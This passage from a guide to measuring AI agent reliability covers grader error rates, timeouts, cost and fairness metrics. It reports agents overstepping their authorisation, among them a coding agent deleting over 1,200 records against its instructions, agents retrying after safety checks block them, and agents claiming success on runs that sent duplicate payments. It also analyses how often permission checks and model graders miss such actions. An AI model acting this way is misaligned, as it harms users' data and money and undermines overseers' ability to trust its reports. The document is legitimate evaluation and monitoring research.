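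The Replit incident shows how much the two meanings can differ. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the company's coding agent destroyed more than 1,200 database records. The agent's instructions forbade this, but its technical permissions must have allowed it, so a count of calls that the permission system refused would not have included the deletion.

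*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a bank list the classes of action an agent may and may not take, then test whether the agent's real credentials match this list. A policy may specify read-only access while the credential also allows changes. Agents working together can also complete an action that none could take alone, for example when one retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it.

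### Overstepping on harmless requests

Qu and colleagues measured how often coding agents do more than the user wanted when nobody is trying to trick them. They wrote 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that contained two junk files and the only copy of some login credentials. An agent that deleted only the junk stayed in scope. An action counted as overeager if the user had not authorised it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a place on a list of sensitive locations.

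The rate of overstepping depended heavily on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks on average, so inaction does not explain the lower rate. However, the results exclude OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make OpenHands look slightly better than it was.

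The prompt's wording also affected the results. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. Without that passage, it overstepped in 13 of them. The difference was 17.1 percentage points in this set but 2.6 in the larger one, where other features of the tasks also varied, so its usual size is uncertain. Still, a test whose prompts state every limit will probably understate how often an agent oversteps when users leave limits out.

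A count also depends on which actions the log records. Qu and colleagues recorded actions through two channels because a log of shell commands alone missed actions the agents took with their built-in file tools.

### Why blocked requests can rise

The number of out-of-scope requests an agent attempts is the number blocked plus the number executed. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) counts every attempt as a violation, even if the tool call returns an error, while Qu and colleagues count only actions that had an effect or read something sensitive. The refund agent's attempt to open another customer's order would be a violation in *ScopeBench* but not in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

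Suppose the refund agent attempts 100 out-of-scope requests in March and the scaffold blocks 40 of them. In April, the scaffold blocks 60. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

| | Attempted | Blocked | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| April, if the agent behaves worse | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| April, if blocking improves | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| April, if the requests are harder | 150 | 60 | 90 |

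If blocking improved, customers are safer than in March even though the blocked count rose by half. Worse behaviour and harder requests can produce the same total, so the shop can tell them apart only by looking at each type of request. For example, the agent might attempt an out-of-scope call on 0.5% of routine requests and 5.5% of difficult ones in both months. If 1,000 of March's 10,000 requests were difficult, it would attempt 100 such calls. If 2,000 of April's 10,000 were difficult, it would attempt 150, although its behaviour on each type had not changed.

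Retries inflate the blocked count further. An agent usually tries another way after Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, and if that attempt is also out of scope, one goal produces two blocked requests. Counting runs with at least one block, rather than individual blocks, avoids this problem.

The out-of-scope requests that get executed cause the damage, and they are the hardest to count because no system refused them. A person or a model has to read the traces to find them.

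### Compliance and severity

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score from two metrics:

- compliance = the share of tasks with no breach
- harm score = 1 − the average severity of the worst breach in each task that has one
- safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks. Eighteen breaches are low severity (0.25), one is medium (0.5) and one is high (1.0). Compliance is 0.98. The average severity is 0.30, so the harm score is 0.70 and the safety score is 0.994. Even if the high-severity breach deleted a database, replacing it with a low-severity one would raise the safety score by less than 0.001.

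The harm score can also get worse when the agent improves, so it can mislead someone who tracks it alone. If a developer prevents all 18 mild breaches, compliance rises to 0.998, but the harm score falls from 0.70 to 0.25 because the two remaining breaches have an average severity of 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint because an average hides a single disaster among many ordinary runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* uses pass-or-fail floors in the same way, so an agent that fails one gets no reliability certificate, however good its average. A floor for the refund agent might be that it never sends money to the wrong customer.

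### What a clean record can show

A test can easily miss a breach that is rare enough. If each run has probability p of a breach and the runs are independent, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a breach, the breach rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month, that would be about ten breaches a month.

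Small tests often miss rare out-of-scope requests. If an agent makes such a request in 2% of runs, five test runs will miss it 90% of the time. For the agent that never overstepped in 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues give an upper limit of 4.8% on the rate of overstepping. Testing alone can't practically establish very low limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure to demonstrate.

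These limits assume that the runs are independent and resemble real requests. If the shop runs 60 requests 50 times each, it has 3,000 runs but has tried only 60 situations. Suppose the agent always oversteps on one type of request, such as those from customers with two accounts, and that type makes up 1% of requests. There is a 55% chance that none of the 60 test requests is of that type, in which case none of the 3,000 runs will show the agent overstepping.

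The limits also hold only if every breach is detected. If a grader misses 17% of breaches, 3,000 runs without a flag are consistent with a breach rate as high as about 0.12%.

### Rules, models and people as graders

An automated grader can be a fixed rule or a model that reads the trace. Caldwell and colleagues compared what each can detect. They gave eight models 30 computer-security tasks and stated what was off limits. An agent could complete a task only by breaking those limits, so every completed task proved a violation. Agents completed the task in 227 of 1,440 runs.

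A grader built on Claude Sonnet 5 then read the other 1,213 traces and flagged 331. A fixed rule that searched for the task's secret answer would have found only 46 of the 331. In the other 285, the agent had exceeded its scope without finding the answer. These violation rates are far higher than a company should expect in ordinary use, where an agent usually has a permitted way to do the job.

People don't always agree on what is out of scope either. Five experts reviewed 100 traces from the same project, and all five agreed on only 68. The grader matched the experts on 67 of those 68. Against the majority opinion, it had nine false alarms, but one or two experts had also seen a violation in eight of these.

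Other model graders have done much worse, one by flagging too many violations and another by missing most of them. *PROBE* (2026) compares a grader with two people on 207 decisions about whether an agent had broken a policy. The people found violations in 20% of cases and the grader in 77%, with 121 false alarms and four misses. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models found only one of the five violations that people had marked in 30 runs. The committee agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs, one fewer than a grader that never flagged anything would have.

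Fixed rules give more repeatable grades, though not always more accurate ones. A person rechecked 50 runs graded by Qu and colleagues' rules. The rules had missed no violations, but only 76% of their flags were correct. All the false alarms came from one of the 24 types of task, so the researchers knew which rule to repair.

Graders are easier to check if they have to cite evidence. Caldwell and colleagues required theirs to name the tool call that broke the limit and the clause it broke. In 70 of the 74 traces where most experts saw a violation, the grader named at least one call that three or more experts had also marked. A reviewer can confirm such a flag by reading one call and its surroundings instead of the whole trace.

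### The error rates of one permission check

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the automated check in Claude Code. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

The second figure, 17%, is imprecise because it is based on only nine misses among 52 actions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, and the check may be better or worse at catching actions that nobody noticed.

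In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The difficult part was therefore determining the user's intent, which can't be done from a permission list.

Anthropic has measured the same check on other sets of actions.

| Test set | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions (March 2026) | 17% |
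| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers (August 2026) | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, before and after improvements to the check (August 2026) | 12%, then 7% |

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81%, which they attribute to a very different workload.

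Anthropic changed the check between March and August, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. But the two March figures come from the same version and differ by a factor of three. A miss rate describes a grader on a particular set of cases, and Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

False-alarm rates also depend on the test set. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule that required an agent's steps to follow a fixed sequence. The rule caught all 50 planted errors of one type and raised no false alarms on clean runs. On runs by actual agents, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the study's main checker had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained faults that the checker missed, but a company that had seen only the results from clean runs would have expected no flags.

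### Why most flags can be false

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is how common out-of-scope actions are. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, one in 1,000 of them is out of scope, and the company's grader has the error rates Anthropic reported in March. The grader flags 830 of the 1,000 out-of-scope actions and 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That is 0.48% of all actions, and only 17% of the flags are correct.

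| Out-of-scope actions per million | Real ones flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The uncertainty in the miss rate hardly affects this result. If the grader missed 9% of out-of-scope actions, 19% of its flags would be real, and if it missed 30%, 15% would be. When violations are rare, the share of real flags depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate.

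False alarms also hide changes in behaviour. If the share of out-of-scope actions doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of actions flagged would rise by only 17%, from 0.48% to 0.57%.

Anthropic's check works in two stages. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Among the million actions, the first stage alone would produce about 85,000 false alarms and miss 66 out-of-scope actions. Adding the second stage would cut false alarms to about 4,000 but raise misses to 170. A company that only wants to count violations might accept different error rates from one that has to interrupt its engineers each time an action is flagged.

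A low false-alarm rate per action can still produce a high rate per run. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in a run as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of harmless calls and each call has an independent probability p of a false alarm. At 0.4% per call, 8% of harmless runs with 20 calls would contain a false alarm, as would 33% of those with 100 calls. In real runs, false alarms may cluster, which would lower these shares.

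Anthropic quotes a figure from its customer Gusto, a payroll company, as evidence that the check is useful. The check blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce the same 10% if each session had 26 harmless actions. Without knowing how many of the blocks were justified, we can't tell how much protection they provided.

### Recovering the true rate

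If a company knows its grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of actions flagged to the share that were really out of scope. The flags consist of the violations that the grader catches and the harmless actions that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

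true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.00483 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004), or about 0.001, the one in 1,000 that the example started with. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and statisticians have long used it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

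Caldwell and colleagues applied this correction to agents. To find their grader's error rates, they had an expert read 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had not, without knowing which were which. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the other 50. They estimated from this that the grader had a false-alarm rate of 9.5% and no misses. For Claude Opus 4.8, the correction lowered the estimated share of runs with a violation from 30% to 23%.

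### When the correction fails

**Rare violations.** Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Write f for the flag rate among n actions and t for the true rate. The false-alarm rate a comes from m₀ harmless actions that people have labelled, and the miss rate b from m₁ out-of-scope ones. Then

(standard error)² = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

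With a million actions and the sample sizes from Anthropic's March test, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.1% has a 95% interval from zero to about 0.25%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured as 0.4%, or 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls. With so few false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.29% to 0.54%, a range wider than the 0.1% the company wants to measure. To narrow the estimate's interval to 0.05 points either side, people would have to label more than 100,000 harmless actions.

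**Weak graders.** The formula divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the error rates add up to 1, the grader flags harmless and out-of-scope actions equally often, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) rules this out by assuming that the grader does better than random guessing. A grader that does only slightly better is still of little use. The counts in *PROBE* imply a miss rate of about 10% and a false-alarm rate of about 73%, so the divisor is 0.17. Every percentage point of error in the flag rate would become about six points in the corrected rate.

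**Borrowed error rates.** Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when violations become more or less common, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. But those rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

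These were exam answers, but Caldwell and colleagues' grader shows the same danger with agents. Its false-alarm rate was 34.6% on the 100 traces that five experts had labelled, compared with 9.5% in the later check. Using the earlier figure in the correction would have given six of the eight models a negative violation rate among the runs the grader reviewed. The shop should therefore measure the grader's error rates again whenever it changes the agent, and separately for each agent it wants to compare.

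Fiedler got steadier results from PPI++, which takes the violation rate that people find in a labelled sample of the same model's output and adjusts it according to how often the grader flags the sample and how often it flags everything else. PPI++ also works poorly for rare events, since a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain only about one that was out of scope.

For rare violations, labelling flags is more efficient than labelling random actions. Suppose people read 500 of the 4,826 flags in the example and confirm 86 of them. The grader then caught real violations in about 0.08% of all actions, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.10%. This calculation doesn't use the false-alarm rate, but it gives a minimum because it leaves out the violations the grader missed. Dividing the result by the share of violations the grader catches gives an estimate of the total, again about 0.1%.

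The miss rate is harder to check. Caldwell and colleagues' expert found no violations in 50 unflagged runs, but by the rule for clean records, up to 6% of such runs could still contain one, or about 50 of the 882 unflagged runs. In the example with a million actions, the grader misses 170 violations among about 995,000 unflagged actions, so a person would have to read nearly 6,000 actions on average to find one. The shop would do better to plant known out-of-scope requests in copies of real traces and count how many the grader flags, although the result would again depend on which requests it planted.

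## Timeouts, cost and other operational metrics

A company can measure timeouts and costs without a grader, but these metrics can still mislead, mostly because summaries often leave out the runs that went badly.

### What each metric measures

| Metric | How to calculate it | What a rise may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout rate | Runs that hit the time limit, out of all runs started | Unanswered requests and half-finished work |
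| Latency percentile | The time within which a given share of runs finish, such as 50% (the median) or 99% | Customers who wait far longer than most |
| Tool-error rate | Tool calls that return an error, out of all tool calls | A broken tool, or an agent that misuses it |
| Retry rate | Calls that repeat a failed call, out of all tool calls | Duplicate actions, such as a second refund |
| Loop rate | Runs in which the agent keeps repeating nearly the same action without progress, out of all runs | Spending on runs that will fail |
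| Steps or cost per successful task | Steps or spending in all runs, divided by the number of tasks done correctly | An agent that costs more than it is worth |
| Recovery time | The time from an error until the agent has repaired it or worked around it | Long waits and repairs that don't work |

In the lamp run, one of the five tool calls timed out, so the tool-error rate was 20%, or 40% if the shop also counts the lookup that the scaffold refused. The run finished, so it doesn't count towards the timeout rate for runs. The recovery time depends on when the shop starts measuring. The agent repeated the lookup two seconds after the error, but by then the customer had waited 32 seconds since the agent first asked for the order.

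### Timeouts as missing results

Suppose the shop handles each request in one run and stops any run that reaches ten minutes. Of 1,000 runs, 60 time out, and 47 of the other 940 end with the wrong result. The error rate among finished runs is 47/940, or 5%. Including the 60 timeouts, 107 of the 1,000 requests failed, or 10.7%.

A timeout is a missing result because nobody knows how the run would have ended. With unlimited time, the agent's error rate would have been 4.7% if all 60 timed-out runs had ended correctly and 10.7% if none had. The 5% error rate among finished runs is a fair estimate only if the timed-out runs would have gone wrong about as often.

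That is unlikely, because difficult requests tend to take longer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a five-hour limit, and the grader scores whatever files the agent has produced by then. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Runs on the hardest tasks timed out about twice as often as runs on the easiest, but timed-out runs also scored lower than other runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

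A shorter limit can therefore make the error rate look better. Suppose the shop cuts its limit to five minutes and another 100 runs time out, 75 of which would have ended correctly and 25 wrongly.

| | Ten-minute limit | Five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that time out | 60 | 160 |
| Runs that finish | 940 | 840 |
| Finished runs with the wrong result | 47 | 22 |
| Error rate among finished runs | 5.0% | 2.6% |
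| Requests that failed | 10.7% | 18.2% |

Testers disagree about which missing results count against an agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, counts timeouts as the agent's failures but replaces runs that ended because a model provider's service failed. It scored 768 runs and left unscored another 215 that ended because of a provider failure. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared companies that host the same open models, it retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a failure, because it wanted to measure how the choice of host affects results. The shop's customer gets no refund whether the agent times out or the provider's service fails, so the shop should count both kinds of failure and record the cause separately.

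### How limits change which strategies work

A run can also end because it exceeds its memory or processor limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing environment. Anthropic's servers guaranteed each run the recommended resources but killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard's servers tolerated such spikes.

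Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times the recommended amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change |
| From three times the recommended amount to no cap | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
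| From the strict limit to no cap | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points |

Providing up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but had no clear effect on the score. If the extra resources made no difference to the score, chance alone would produce a change at least this large 40% of the time. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

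Beyond that point, the success rate rose by more than the error rate fell, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let the agent use approaches that need a lot of it. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many standard data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory during installation, before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects which strategy succeeds, and may affect how models rank.

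The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, the set of software repair problems, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match.

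Time limits can affect results even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on an updated Terminal-Bench were timeouts. With more time, a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five points, so the lower-scoring scaffolds were mostly slower rather than less capable. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which has longer tasks and a 90-minute limit, 79% of unresolved runs were timeouts.

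A tight time limit could also favour the wrong behaviour at the shop. An agent that checks for a voucher and asks for a photograph of the lamp may time out, while one that immediately refunds the list price will finish.

### Why medians hide the long runs

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published timing and cost data from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for everyday research work. The data cover 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. Response time here excludes the time the agent spent waiting for the user's next message.

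| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time per request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The mean cost of a session was 16 times the median, so a budget based on the median would be far too low. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each, so they accounted for at least 18% of all spending.

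The median can also stay the same while the longest runs change. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout late 2025, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. This may simply mean that users were giving the agent more ambitious work, but longer runs also give an agent more time to do something wrong before anyone checks.

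Timeouts distort the high percentiles of run time. At the shop with a ten-minute limit, 6% of runs time out, so the 95th percentile must be more than ten minutes, but the shop can't tell how much more. If it drops those runs from its calculation, it will report a 95th percentile below ten minutes. Users who stop a slow agent have a similar effect, because they cut the run short before it reaches the limit.

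A few slow tool calls often cause the long waits. In Zhu and colleagues' data, calls of over a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. According to *SAGA* (2026), half the calls to web services in one production dataset finished within 0.85 seconds, but 1% took 45 seconds or more. If the shop's order system behaved like this, its 30-second limit would cut off at least 1% of calls and affect at least 18% of runs that make 20 independent calls.

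How much a delay matters depends on the job. Ten seconds of silence on the phone may lose a customer, but a ten-minute run that prepares an insurance form overnight does no harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents in live or pilot use. Of the 53 who answered a question about speed, 66% said their users could accept a wait of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. Only five of the 20 teams interviewed needed real-time answers, including two that ran voice agents. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, so these shares may not be typical.

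Figures from live systems are hard to use without definitions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud computing, lists an agent that helped run Alibaba Cloud's servers for over a year. The entry gives a median latency of 4.2 seconds but no figure for the slowest responses. It also gives an accuracy of 96.5% and an "agent error rate" of 7.1%, which add up to more than 100%, so they must measure different things.

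### Half-finished work and duplicate actions

A run that times out may have done all, part or none of its work. If the refund agent pays a customer but times out before recording the payment on her order, a new run will see an order with no refund and may pay her again. In the month when 400 runs timed out, the scaffold restarted each one. If 5% of those runs had already paid, the shop could have sent up to 20 customers a second refund, even though its figures show only ten unanswered requests.

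A single tool call can cause the same problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes calls that time out after the service has acted, calls whose effects become visible only later, and calls that only partly complete. It proposes that the scaffold check whether an action has taken effect before retrying it.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Microsoft researcher Li (2026) tested when agents can avoid repeating an action by checking whether it has already happened before they retry. Li ran agents 25,930 times in a simulation of six services, including billing and email, and made selected calls fail. When the service had carried out the action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the original request was still on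 its way, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again, and both requests later took effect.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the original request is lost for good in one case and delayed in another. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. To complete the task in the first case, the agent must eventually send the request again. If the delay is long enough, it will also resend the request in the second case, and the action will happen twice.

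Waiting before the check helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the right number of actions in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to the right number in only 84%.

A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts only once on each label, so sending the request again with the same label is harmless. When every service accepted these keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

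These rates apply to runs in which Li deliberately caused a fault, so duplicates should be much rarer in ordinary use. But the agent reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so the shop can't rely on the agent's closing messages to find them. It has to compare its payment records with its orders, and count the orders with more than one refund and the payments not recorded in any order.

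### Tool errors, loops and recovery

A tool-error rate is a poor guide to whether tasks succeed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks in ServiceNow, a business software system. Successful and failed runs had similar rates of tool errors, because the agent generally recovered from them. A small cluster of failed runs had more than 30 tool calls each, which suggests the agent sometimes got stuck in a loop.

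Recovery depends partly on the tool's error message. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three coding agents recovered from 70% of 590 errors. The rate was over 85% when the message identified the fault precisely, as a compiler's messages do, but only 17% when the message was an ambiguous sign of a configuration problem. The shop might therefore reduce its agent's recovery time by rewriting an unhelpful error message.

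*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents typically keep working after a mistake that has already made success impossible. Recovery attempts that lasted much longer than the usual successful ones rarely worked, so the study recommends capping them. Like other limits, though, a cap would end some slow recoveries that were about to succeed.

A fault outside the model can cause a high loop rate. *AgentLens* (2026) describes runs in which Kimi K2.6 sent wrongly formatted tool calls and often repeated them almost unchanged after an error message, which led to frequent timeouts. The cause was a bug at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers.

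### Cost per successful task

An agent that costs 10 cents a run and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per successful task, while one that costs 15 cents a run and succeeds 90% of the time costs about 17 cents. Neither figure includes the damage from errors, and overpaying one customer by $24 costs as much as 240 runs of the first agent.

Unless these metrics are linked to success, a failed run that used little time or memory looks efficient. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two agents on 23 prompts. One agent did at least as well as the other on 18 of them while using no more time or memory, but both agents failed on ten of those 18.

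Failed tasks can also cost more than successful ones. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. Models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens per problem. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably detect problems they are unable to solve. Across repeated attempts at the same problem, a model's most expensive run used on average about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and up to 30 times as many. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than moderately priced ones, and they included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

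Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. In Zhu and colleagues' data, about 60% of the cost came from the model rereading earlier parts of the session, even though providers charge about a tenth of the usual input price for this. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tools' output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing.

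### Resource consistency and fault robustness

Rabanser and colleagues measure how predictable an agent's use of resources is. For each resource, such as money or time, they take the successful runs of a task and divide the standard deviation by the mean. The result is the coefficient of variation (CV). Then

resource consistency = exp(−average CV across resources)

Suppose the refund agent handles the same request correctly five times. Four runs cost 10 cents and take 45 seconds each, and one costs 60 cents and takes 70 seconds. The mean and standard deviation of the cost are both 20 cents, so the CV for cost is 1. The mean time is 50 seconds and the standard deviation is 10 seconds, so the CV for time is 0.2. The average CV is 0.6, and the score is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. If all five runs had cost the same and taken the same time, the score would have been 1.

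The score doesn't depend on how many resources the agent uses, so an agent that always takes an hour also scores 1. It covers only successful runs, so it leaves out timeouts and failed loops, which may be the largest unexpected costs. The shop should report the score next to the timeout rate and the total cost.

Fault robustness is the robustness score described earlier, with failed tool calls as the changed condition:

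fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

If the refund agent's success rate falls from 80% to 72% when a tester makes some calls fail, the agent scores 0.9. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% gets the same score. The score also depends on which faults the tester chooses. If every failed call leaves the shop's systems unchanged, retrying is always safe, and an agent that retries without checking will score well. To find out whether the agent would pay a customer twice, the tester also has to include calls in which the payment goes through but the reply gets lost.

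## Error rates by population and consistent outcomes across groups

An agent's overall error rate can look steady while a small group of customers fares much worse than the rest. Suppose the shop's refund agent makes errors in 4% of its 9,700 monthly runs for customers who write in standard English and in 6% of its 300 runs for customers who write in another dialect. The overall error rate is 4.06%. If the rate for the smaller group doubled to 12%, the overall rate would rise only to 4.24%.

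### Error rates and group consistency

To calculate an error rate by group, the shop divides the errors in a group's runs by the number of that group's runs. For a decision such as a refund, it should also separate two kinds of error:

- false denial rate = valid requests that the agent refuses / all valid requests
- false approval rate = invalid requests that the agent pays / all invalid requests

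Two groups can have the same overall error rate even though customers in only one of them lose money, because the agent refuses valid requests from that group and pays invalid requests from the other.

Group consistency is the extent to which comparable people in different groups get the same outcomes from the agent. If customers in two groups send the same evidence of a broken lamp, and the agent approves 90% of requests from one group and 80% from the other, the gap is 10 percentage points. An agent that always approves requests from one group and always refuses those from the other has no group consistency, even though it has perfect run consistency because its decisions never change from run to run.

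Somebody has to decide which customers count as comparable. Two customers with the same order and the same photograph clearly do, but it is harder to say whether a customer who has had three refunds is comparable to one who has had none.

### Why fairness criteria can conflict

Fairness criteria can conflict when groups differ in their base rates, here the share of requests that are valid. In one invented example, the agent refuses 5% of valid requests and pays 20% of invalid ones, whatever the customer's age.

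| | Older customers | Younger customers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid requests | 900 | 600 |
| Valid requests refused | 45 | 30 |
| Invalid requests paid | 20 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Share of approvals that were right | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| Overall error rate | 6.5% | 11.0% |

The false denial and false approval rates are the same for both groups, but the figures in the last three rows differ. To equalise the approval rates, the shop would have to refuse more valid requests from older customers or pay more invalid ones from younger customers, which would make the false denial or false approval rates unequal. Even a perfect agent would approve 90% of older customers' requests and 60% of younger customers'.

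The shop therefore has to choose which gap matters most. For refunds, the false denial rate is a sensible choice because it measures how often customers are refused money they are owed. The choice also depends on the labels being correct. If staff used to reject younger customers' requests too readily, and the shop treats those decisions as correct, the base rates in the table are wrong.

### CHAI's fairness measures

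The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends four fairness measures for agents. A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race or sex.

| Measure | What it assesses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Unfairness Level | How much the agent's actions would change if a person's protected attribute changed and the legitimate causes stayed the same | 0.05 or less |
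| Multi-Agent Demographic Parity Fairness Score | Whether any group has a systematic advantage in the outcomes | None |
| Predictive Parity Ratio | The share of positive decisions that were right in one group, divided by the share in another, taking the lowest ratio | None |
| Fairness Constraint Evaluation | Whether the system includes explicit fairness rules, and whether somebody tested them | None |

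In the refund example, the Predictive Parity Ratio is 87.7 / 97.7, or 0.90, even though the agent's two error rates are the same for both groups. Someone who looked only at this ratio might blame the agent for a gap caused by the groups' different base rates.

The 0.05 threshold comes from research on programs that learn a series of decisions from past data, not on language models. In the example CHAI cites, two ordinary programs scored 0.407 and 0.446, and a corrected one scored 0.042. The program that scored 0.446 was labelled "Unaware", which usually means that a program doesn't receive the protected attribute, so withholding the attribute did not make it fair. CHAI treats these values as reference points and advises organisations to set their own from local data.

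### Small groups

The shop's data show a gap of 2 points between the 6% error rate in 300 runs and the 4% rate in 9,700. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 9,700 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 300) = 0.027

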